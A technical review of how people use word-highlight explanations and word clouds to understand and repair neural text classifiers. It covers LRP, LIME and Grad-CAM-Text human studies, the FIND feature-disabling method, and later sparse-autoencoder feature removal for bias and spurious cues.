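The lukewarm review of a kitchen tool shows what participants had to work with. The network had correctly classified it as positive.

| Method | Evidence for "positive" | Counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | "helps", "wanted", "comfortably" | "someone", "else", "not" |
| LRP, words | "6", "not", "are" | "open", "tips", a colon |
| LRP, n-grams | "not what I wanted", "about 6" between", "are hard, not" | "in my hand and", ": These would", ". The tips open" |
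| Grad-CAM-Text | ". The tips open", "I wanted: These", "comfortably in my hand" | "Hope this helps someone", "not rubbery texture like", "not what I wanted" |
| Decision trees | "imagined. The tips" | "would be ok", "are. I wanted", "'d imagined." |

A person who saw only LRP's single words would have almost no basis for guessing the review's class. With LRP's n-grams, the person would probably guess that the review was negative. LIME's words suggest the right class, but "comfortably" comes from the complaint about the handles. DeepLIFT selected the same words and n-grams as LRP, as one would expect if the biases had little effect.

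### Why LRP did poorly here and well in automatic tests

The deletion test evaluates LRP's ranking of words by how deleting them changes the network's prediction, so the highly ranked words don't have to mean anything to a person. For example, a colon can be part of an n-gram that strongly activates a filter, so deleting it may change the prediction, but a reader can't tell from a colon alone whether a review is positive.

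Joining words into n-grams helps, but LRP's n-grams aren't necessarily the phrases the filters picked. In the worked example, the relevances are 0.05 for "was", 2.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "good". LRP would therefore rank "was not" (2.30) above "not good" (2.00), although no filter picked "was not". Grad-CAM-Text uses only n-grams that at least one filter picked, so it would show "not good". This may be one reason it did so much better than LRP on Amazon.

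The output each method explains may also matter. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran LRP from the score of a single class, whereas LIME measured changes in the probability, which also depends on the other class. But this can't be the full explanation, because Grad-CAM-Text also starts from the class score.

LRP scored even lower when the network's prediction was wrong. With n-grams on the Amazon dataset, its score on the task of guessing the predicted class was 0.45 for correctly classified reviews and 0.08 for misclassified ones. If a network makes a mistake because it relies on an irrelevant phrase, an accurate explanation has to show that phrase. People will find it unconvincing, so the explanation would score low on this task because it is accurate.

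Grad-CAM-Text, however, did as well on misclassified Amazon reviews (0.66) as on correctly classified ones (0.64). Some of the misclassifications may not have been real mistakes. One review in the appendix has a positive label even though it complains that songs were missing from a CD. The network classified it as negative. Grad-CAM-Text's evidence included "not what I was", while LRP's top words were "it", "bought" and a full stop. The study can't show which of these explanations was more faithful, because it measured only what people inferred from them.

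An unconvincing explanation can still be useful. In one uncertain case, the network gave physics a probability of 0.48 and the correct class, computer science, only 0.07. LRP's evidence for physics included "armed bandit settings with" and "derive policy gradients", which are typical of computer science, and the participant confidently chose computer science. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni use this case to explain LRP's success on uncertain abstracts, but the average scores suggest such corrections were not typical.

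### Showing words in context

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing the most relevant words in context when using LRP or DeepLIFT. When people guessed the predicted class, showing n-grams instead of single words raised LRP's score from 0.13 to 0.26 on Amazon and from 0.26 to 0.44 on arXiv. On arXiv, even random n-grams did slightly better than LRP's single words.

The advice is sensible, but the study doesn't isolate the effect of context. Three n-grams contain between 6 and 12 words, so participants saw at least twice as much text as with single words. DeepLIFT gained only 0.02 from n-grams on Amazon. LIME had the highest scores with single words, which suggests the choice of words mattered more than the context. A better test would highlight the same LRP words in the complete text, as most software does.

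*The Explanation Game* (2020) also suggests that people can do without context if the words are informative. Two annotators guessed the labels of film reviews from selected words, shown in shuffled order as a word cloud. They also guessed labels for pairs of sentences, with one sentence shown in full and the other as a word cloud. They guessed better from words with the highest attention weights than from words with the largest gradients. Their accuracy was similar whether the words were chosen by attention, by erasure (which removes words to see how the output changes) or by people.

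Readers can misjudge the importance of words highlighted in the complete text. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) asked crowd workers to rate how important each word was according to a highlighted explanation. Word length, sentence length and repeated exposure to explanations all affected the ratings, although the display stated the importance explicitly. Adjusting the display could compensate for word length and repeated exposure. In a follow-up experiment, *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found that the highlighting of adjacent words also affected the ratings. Context may therefore help people understand a phrase but make it harder to judge how much each word contributed.

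Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for human participants in such studies. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) asked several small language models to predict a classifier's output with the help of explanations. On a sample of film reviews where the classifier was right about half of the time, the language models matched its predictions in only 45% to 53% of cases, because they mostly judged the sentiment themselves. Participants in Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's study could not do the same when guessing the predicted class, because they never saw the full text.

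### Highlights and the quality of decisions

People can understand an explanation and still make no better decisions with it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) discusses earlier experiments in which highlights seemed to help people detect deceptive hotel reviews. In one, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with a model's predictions and highlights. But the model alone was right 87.0% of the time, so people would have done better by always accepting its answer.

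Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the model was about as accurate as people, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Their experiments had 1,626 participants and covered beer reviews, book reviews and questions from a law school admission test. People working with the model did better than either did alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their performance over showing only the model's prediction and confidence. The explanations tended to raise accuracy when the model was right and lower it when the model was wrong.

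In a pilot study with 50 beer reviews and 50 workers per condition, this effect was weaker when the highlights also showed evidence for the other class. Without that evidence, a reader could stop at a highlighted positive opening and miss a negative ending. This supports showing the negative relevances from LRP or the counter-evidence from Grad-CAM-Text, though in the pilot, highlighting both classes gave slightly lower overall accuracy than highlighting only the predicted class.

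*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a similar lack of benefit on a different task. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 other participants judged whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4 supplied the suggested answers, highlights and written reasons. Each participant judged 20 responses in each of five conditions, and four of every 20 suggestions were wrong. The table combines the two groups.

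| What participants saw | Accuracy | Wrong answers when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 70.5% | 52.6% |
| AI's answer | 72.3% | 70.8% |
| Answer and highlights | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Answer and written reasons | 73.7% | 77.4% |
| Answer, highlights and reasons | 74.9% | 77.9% |

Neither highlights nor written reasons significantly improved participants' accuracy, which stayed below the AI's 80%. Written reasons made participants significantly more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but highlights did not. Participants took an average of 6 to 7 seconds per response with only the AI's answer and 11 to 13 seconds with highlights. GPT-4 chose the highlighted passages, so the experiment tests highlighting as a way of presenting explanations, not LRP or Grad-CAM.

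Highlights saved time in another experiment. In *HoT* (2025), a language model highlighted the facts in a question that its answer relied on, and people checked whether the answer was right. They took about 47 seconds, roughly 15 seconds less than without highlights. But they recognized 84% of the correct answers and only 55% of the wrong ones, and the highlights tended to make them believe an answer was right. The questions were arithmetic and reading problems that require following a chain of reasoning, so the time saved may not carry over to classification.

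### Highlights compared with written explanations

Two recent experiments measured how people felt about explanations but not whether their decisions improved. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 online shoppers six product reviews, each with an explanation of why an AI system had judged it fake or genuine. One version of the explanation highlighted words according to LRP, and the other was a short text by ChatGPT. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (strong preference for the highlights) to 2 (strong preference for the text).

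The written explanations did better on every measure, with averages of 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. Many participants found the highlights confusing or arbitrary, although a few liked how quickly they could read them. The ratings for different qualities were so closely correlated (up to 0.99) that they mostly reflect one general preference.

This preference is weak evidence of which explanation was more accurate. The highlights explained one classifier, while ChatGPT classified the reviews itself and wrote reasons based on cues that people had mentioned in interviews. It was told to give a convincing and trustworthy explanation. Naveed and colleagues did not test whether its reasons matched what it had used to classify the reviews. They also argue that highlighting is poorly suited to fake reviews because genuine and fake reviews use much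 the same words. Highlighted words could be more helpful for identifying the subject of a scientific abstract.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) added written explanations to existing graphics. Its 128 participants saw seven graphics, including a heatmap over the words of a biography that a model had used to predict the person's job. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a guide to reading each graphic, using the image and some background information. With these guides, participants rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher on a five-point scale, and their trust in the prediction 0.26 points higher.

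The word heatmap had the highest average rating for understanding of the seven graphics (4.26), which suggests that highlights don't always confuse people. But Truss and colleagues didn't measure how well people actually understood the graphics or how accurate their decisions were. More trust helps only if people trust correct predictions more than wrong ones, which the experiment didn't test. A guide like this could still make LRP highlights easier to read if it describes the calculated relevances without adding invented reasons.

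## Finding and disabling faulty features with word clouds

FIND uses word clouds to repair text classifiers. People look at the cloud for each feature and say which class its phrases suggest. If their answer doesn't match how the network uses the feature, FIND disables the feature and retrains the final layer.

### From a mismatch to a disabled feature

The output weights show which class a feature supports. In their two debugging experiments, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked ten workers to assign each feature's word cloud to one of two classes or to answer that it could be either. FIND disables a feature unless most of the workers pick the class it supports, so it disables features whose phrases suggest the wrong class or no class.

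A mask in the final layer switches the features off:

P = softmax((W ⊙ Q) p + b)

Here p is the feature vector, W is the matrix of output weights, b is the vector of output biases and P is the vector of class probabilities. The mask Q has the same size as W, and ⊙ denotes element-wise multiplication. Every entry of Q starts at 1, and setting column j to 0 removes feature j from all the class scores.

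FIND then retrains W and b on the original texts, with the filters and mask fixed, so that the network can make full use of the remaining features. With 30 features and two classes, the final layer has only 62 parameters (60 weights and 2 biases), while the filters have 27,030. Retraining can't bring back a disabled feature, but it can increase the weight of another feature that responds to the same cue, because the cue still helps to predict the training labels.

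In the worked example, most people would probably say that filter C's phrase, "service was", could suggest either class. Disabling C without retraining lowers the class score of "service was not good" from 2.2 to 2.0 and the score of "service was good" from −0.05 to −0.25. Both classifications stay the same, and the second becomes less borderline. Filter B is riskier because its word cloud contains both "not good" and "was good". People might call it positive or unclear, in which case FIND would disable it. The score of "service was not good" would then drop to −0.8, and the network would no longer classify it as a complaint.

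### Whether people can pick out the useful features

Before trying to repair anything, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether people's ratings of the word clouds are informative about the features. They trained networks on only 500 Yelp restaurant reviews, so that some features would be useful and others would reflect accidents of the small sample. Workers rated each cloud on a five-point scale from mostly positive to mostly negative. If the network used a feature as evidence for a negative review, a rating of "mostly negative" scored 2 points and "mostly positive" scored −2.

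A second task had four product categories and only 100 training texts. For each feature, workers chose a category or "none". The feature's score was its output weight for the chosen category, with its four weights rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

As with the LSTM features, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues ranked the features by average score and disabled one or two groups of ten at a time. The table gives the macro F1 scores, averaged over three networks per task.

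| Features disabled | Yelp reviews | Amazon products |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Ten best-rated | 0.676 | 0.744 |
| Middle ten | 0.710 | 0.785 |
| Ten worst-rated | 0.743 | 0.821 |
| Best and middle | 0.599 | 0.556 |
| Best and worst | 0.678 | 0.669 |
| Middle and worst | 0.705 | 0.754 |

On both tasks, disabling the ten best-rated features did the most damage, disabling the middle ten did less, and disabling the ten worst-rated did the least. This is good evidence that the ratings contain information about the features.

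The evidence that disabling bad features improves a network is much weaker. On Yelp, macro F1 rose by 0.011 without the worst-rated features, but the standard deviation over the three runs was about 0.04. The small gain could still have appeared in every run, but the paper gives only averages, so readers can't compare each repaired network with its original. On Amazon products, macro F1 fell by 0.008, so even the worst-rated features were slightly useful there.

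The size of the Yelp gain also depends on how one calculates macro F1. The published figures are not the averages of the two classes' F1 scores. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues probably averaged precision and recall over the classes before combining them. Averaging the F1 scores instead gives 0.712 for the original networks (0.758 on negative reviews and 0.666 on positive ones) and 0.742 without the worst-rated features (0.754 and 0.730). The gain is then 0.030, still less than the spread.

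On Amazon products, disabling the best-rated group of features reduced performance by 0.085, and disabling the worst-rated group reduced it by 0.008. Disabling both reduced it by 0.160, more than the sum of the two. Some of the worst-rated features could apparently substitute for better ones, so a feature that seems dispensable while all the others are present may matter once some of them are disabled.

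### Gender bias in biographies and abusive language

The second experiment used short biographies of surgeons and nurses. Most of the surgeons were men and most of the nurses were women, so a classifier trained on these texts tends to misclassify female surgeons and male nurses. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues measured this bias with two gaps. The false-positive gap is

|FPR − FPR(male)| + |FPR − FPR(female)|

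where FPR is the overall false-positive rate, here the share of surgeons that the network labels as nurses. If the rate were 10% overall, 5% for men and 20% for women, the gap would be 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. The false-negative gap uses the same formula for nurses labelled as surgeons. A text counts as male or female if it contains a word from a fixed list, such as "his" or "aunt".

The same experiment included a classifier for abusive language, trained on a collection in which texts about women are often labelled as abusive. A false positive in this task is a harmless text that the network classifies as abusive.

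| Task and repair | Features disabled | False-positive gap | False-negative gap | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, original | 0 | 0.250 | 0.338 | 0.950 |
| Biographies, workers' choices | 11.33 | 0.163 | 0.149 | 0.934 |
| Biographies, one annotator | 12 | 0.118 | 0.085 | 0.933 |
| Abusive language, original | 0 | 0.232 | 0.212 | 0.783 |
| Abusive language, workers' choices | 12 | 0.303 | 0.220 | 0.770 |
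| Abusive language, one annotator | 18 | 0.205 | 0.184 | 0.743 |

For the biographies, the workers' choices reduced the false-positive gap by about a third and the false-negative gap by more than half, with a small loss in macro F1. The instructions told workers not to treat gender words as evidence for either occupation. But many clouds contained phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students", which combine gender with the occupation. Most workers said these clouds were relevant to the occupation, so FIND kept the features.

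Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues then asked one annotator to disable every feature whose prominent phrases contained a gender word, even if the phrases also described the job. This stricter rule reduced both gaps further, and macro F1 was almost the same as with the workers' choices.

For abusive language, the workers' choices made the bias worse. The false-positive gap rose by 0.071, more than twice the standard deviation between runs (about 0.03). The cause seems to be the same kind of mixed feature, with phrases such as "these girls are terrible". The workers correctly recognised this as abusive, which matched the output weights, so the feature stayed enabled.

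Switching such a feature on or off can't repair it. Suppose a three-word filter gives "girls are terrible" a score of 5.0 and "meals are terrible" a score of 3.0, and its output weight for abuse is 0.5. The word "girls" then adds 1.0 more to the class score than "meals" does. Disabling the filter removes this bias, but also removes the 1.5 that both phrases receive, which has nothing to do with gender. Changing the filter's weights for the first word could separate the two, but FIND doesn't change them.

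This explains why the bias remained, but not why it grew. It may have grown because the final layer, retrained without the 12 disabled features, had to rely more on the rest, including those that combined abuse with gender. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues called the increase unexpected and did not test an explanation.

The annotator's rule required disabling 18 of the 30 features for this task. Disabling them lowered the false-positive gap by 0.027, which is within the spread between runs. The F1 score for abusive texts dropped from 0.682 to 0.614.

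The workers' choices again increased the bias when the same networks were tested on comments from Wikipedia, and the annotator's rule barely changed the false-positive gap. However, this was a poor test of the repair, because even the original networks had an F1 score of only 0.179 for abusive comments in this collection.

### Texts from another source

The third experiment tested whether disabling features helps a network classify texts unlike its training data. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues trained networks on 863 newsgroup posts about atheism or Christianity, then tested them on other posts from the same collection and on 1,819 web pages about the two subjects. For a second task, they trained networks on 3,000 reviews of clothes, shoes and jewellery and tested them on reviews of other things. Workers answered the same kind of question as in the second experiment.

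| Training texts | Test texts | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Newsgroup posts | 0.853 | 0.828 |
| Newsgroup posts | Religion web pages | 0.731 | 0.799 |
| Clothing reviews | Clothing reviews | 0.862 | 0.856 |
| Clothing reviews | Music reviews | 0.695 | 0.701 |
| Clothing reviews | Mixed product reviews | 0.793 | 0.797 |

The gain of 0.068 on the religion web pages is the clearest success in the paper, since the original networks' scores varied by only about 0.01 between runs. FIND disabled an average of 14.33 features for this task. The names in the word clouds for atheism, such as "Keith", can help classify other posts from the same newsgroup but are useless on a web page by someone else. The F1 score for atheism rose by about 15 percentage points from 0.567.

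The loss on newsgroup posts is therefore to be expected from a successful repair, because the names did predict the right answer there. So an ordinary test set can make a repair look harmful, and someone who chose features by their effect on held-out posts would have kept the names.

The improvements on product reviews were much smaller. Based on workers' answers, FIND disabled six features, one of which responded to phrases like "my 3 year old", common in happy reviews of children's clothes. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that most features in these networks were already relevant to sentiment, so there was less to repair. The gains on music and mixed reviews were statistically significant, but a test set of 100,000 mixed reviews can make even a gain of 0.004 significant.

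### Missing comparisons

None of the three experiments disabled features at random. In the first, comparing the three groups of features partly makes up for this. On Yelp, the average macro F1 after disabling one group of ten was 0.710, compared with 0.743 after disabling the worst-rated group, so the workers' ratings were clearly more useful than an arbitrary choice. The second and third experiments have no such comparison. Having fewer features might make a network less biased, or less dependent on names, regardless of which features are disabled. The abusive language result is some evidence against this, since disabling 12 features increased the gaps.

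The experiments also don't separate the effects of masking and retraining. A network with a retrained final layer but no mask would have shown how much the extra training changes the results by itself. More training on the same newsgroup posts seems unlikely to help with web pages, but it could have affected the smaller differences.

FIND also does not compare the workers' ranking of the features with an automatic one, such as a ranking by output weights or by the loss in performance on a validation set. For the first experiment, a validation set might have done as well as 300 human answers. Human judgement has a clearer advantage for bias and unfamiliar texts, because a validation set drawn from the training collection contains the same misleading patterns.

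Each result is an average over only three networks. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues devised the stricter rule for gender words only after seeing how the workers' choices had turned out, and they tested it on the same texts. Its success on biographies is plausible because the rule follows from the contents of the clouds, but a new collection of texts would have been a fairer test.

### Feedback on features and feedback on words

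A year after FIND, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies in which real or simulated people used explanations to fix language-processing models. FIND was the only one that collected feedback on learned features. Most of the text classification studies asked people which words were relevant.

In one study, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin showed workers LIME explanations of ten predictions by an SVM trained on newsgroup posts. The workers marked irrelevant words, which the researchers deleted from the training texts before retraining the classifier. The classifier did better on unfamiliar texts after each of three rounds. The religion web pages in FIND's third experiment come from this work.

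Deleting words works with any classifier, and for names such as "Keith" it may be simpler than disabling features. It also keeps the useful phrases that share a filter with a name. But FIND's 30 word clouds cover the whole training set, whereas word feedback covers only the predictions that people see. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni found no study that compared ways of updating a model, so it's unclear which approach works better.

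The survey reports that FIND was more effective on significant faults than on subtle ones, and gives gender bias in abusive language detection as an example of a significant fault. That is an odd choice, because the workers' answers increased the bias on that task. The newsgroup names would have been a better example.

The review of human behaviour offers some support for FIND's simple questions. People tend to comment on the few features that differ most from what they expect, and untrained people are bad at deciding how much to adjust weights. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend combining several people's answers. In FIND's second experiment, one annotator did better than ten workers but also followed a different rule, so the comparison doesn't show how many judges are needed.

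In the original FIND paper, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues acknowledged that the method could expose sensitive training texts, that judging many features takes a lot of work, and that one feature can detect both useful and harmful patterns. For the last problem, they suggested combining FIND with representations that keep different patterns separate.

### Removing features from language models

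Sparse autoencoders provide one such representation for language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions chosen from a large set:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ vᵢ + b + error

Here x is the internal vector, vᵢ is a direction, fᵢ is its strength and b is a constant. For any word, most of the fᵢ are zero. Researchers also call the directions "features", and each is meant to respond to a single recognisable pattern.

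Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used these features for a repair method called SHIFT, which closely resembles FIND:

1. Train a classifier on top of a language model, and use integrated gradients to find the sparse features with the largest effect on its predictions.
2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each feature most strongly and the words whose probabilities change when the feature is removed.
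3. Set the features that the person judges irrelevant to zero.
4. If necessary, train the classifier further on the original data.

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on biographies from the same source as FIND's, but made the problem harder. In their training set, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so it was impossible to tell from the labels whether the task was to recognise the job or the gender. They used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and judged 55 of 67 influential features irrelevant to the profession.

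The table shows percent accuracy on a balanced test set. The worst group is the combination of gender and profession with the lowest accuracy. Gender accuracy should be close to 50%, since a classifier that ignores gender can only match it by chance.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
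| Same, then retrained | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

Unlike FIND's experiments, this one measures the effects of removing features and retraining separately. Removal accounts for 26.6 of the 31.2 percentage points gained in profession accuracy. Retraining adds another 13 points for the worst group, which suggests that it may also have contributed noticeably to FIND's results.

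Marks and colleagues had planned to judge neurons, the model's own internal units, in the same way, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Even when they chose neurons with the help of gender labels, removing them worked much less well than removing features.

SHIFT is meant to work even if nobody knows in advance what the misleading cue is. Marks and colleagues knew it was gender, because they had built the training set around it. An annotator without this knowledge might have missed some of the 55 features. They also tested only one pair of professions and a cue that is easy to recognise.

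### Replacing the human judge

Later researchers have mostly tried to automate the human step. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the person with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They scored each repair as

(accuracy after removal − original accuracy) / (accuracy with balanced training − original accuracy)

By this measure, the human-guided removal in *Sparse Feature Circuits* scores 26.6/31.1, or 0.86. The language model's judgements agreed only moderately with human labels (kappa 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession). It often missed a feature's relation to a concept.

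*SAEBench* (2025) turned this procedure into a standard benchmark for sparse autoencoders. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, recommends against using the benchmark. An autoencoder's score sometimes fell with more training, and on artificial data with known features, worse autoencoders could score higher when the test removed many features. These results are a problem for ranking autoencoders, but they don't show that removing features fails to repair classifiers.

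*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (Mu and Chen, 2026) applied the idea to hospital discharge notes. Its classifiers predict whether a patient will die within 30 days of leaving hospital, and can pick up on templates, separators and standard phrases that are unrelated to the patient's health. A language model labels each sparse feature as relevant or as an artefact. Mu and Chen subtract the artefacts from the internal vectors before training the later layers, so the classifiers can't learn to use them. These classifiers did better than the same models with ordinary training.

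Mu and Chen check what the trained classifier relies on by multiplying each sparse feature's strength by the gradient of the class score in that feature's direction. This is the same gradient-times-input method, applied to features instead of word vectors. On 30 notes, the feature ranking from this method had a correlation of 0.976 with the ranking from removing each feature in turn.

A statistical test can also screen for misleading cues. *UNMASK* (2026) takes texts that contain a cue but don't belong to the class associated with it, and checks whether the classifier chooses that class more often than when the cue is absent. For the biographies, one could compare how often the classifier labels surgeons as nurses with and without the word "she". The test requires examples whose label doesn't match the cue, and the training set of male professors and female nurses contained none.

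*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for AI-generated text whose structure is the closest to FIND's. The detector takes each sparse feature's highest value anywhere in a text, multiplies these values by a mask of ones and zeros, and passes the result to a linear classifier. A language model writes a short description of each feature from example texts, and another prompt tests whether the description is good enough to predict how strongly the feature responds to other texts. The mask keeps only features whose descriptions pass this test.

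When the autoencoders were adapted to the detection texts, the detector had an F1 score of 0.922 on an unfamiliar test collection, both with and without the mask. An ordinary fine-tuned model scored 0.752. When the autoencoders were not adapted, the mask lowered the score from 0.889 to 0.809, so requiring accurate descriptions can make the detector worse.

This mask selects features that people can understand, but those features may still be irrelevant to the task. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a sparse feature that separated human texts from ChatGPT's quite well but responded mostly to punctuation. In the paper's dataset, the AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. Dugan and colleagues' mask would keep this feature if its description were accurate, whereas a person using FIND could reject it. The fault could also be found without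 a sparse autoencoder, because an ordinary logistic regression classifier also responded most strongly to punctuation.
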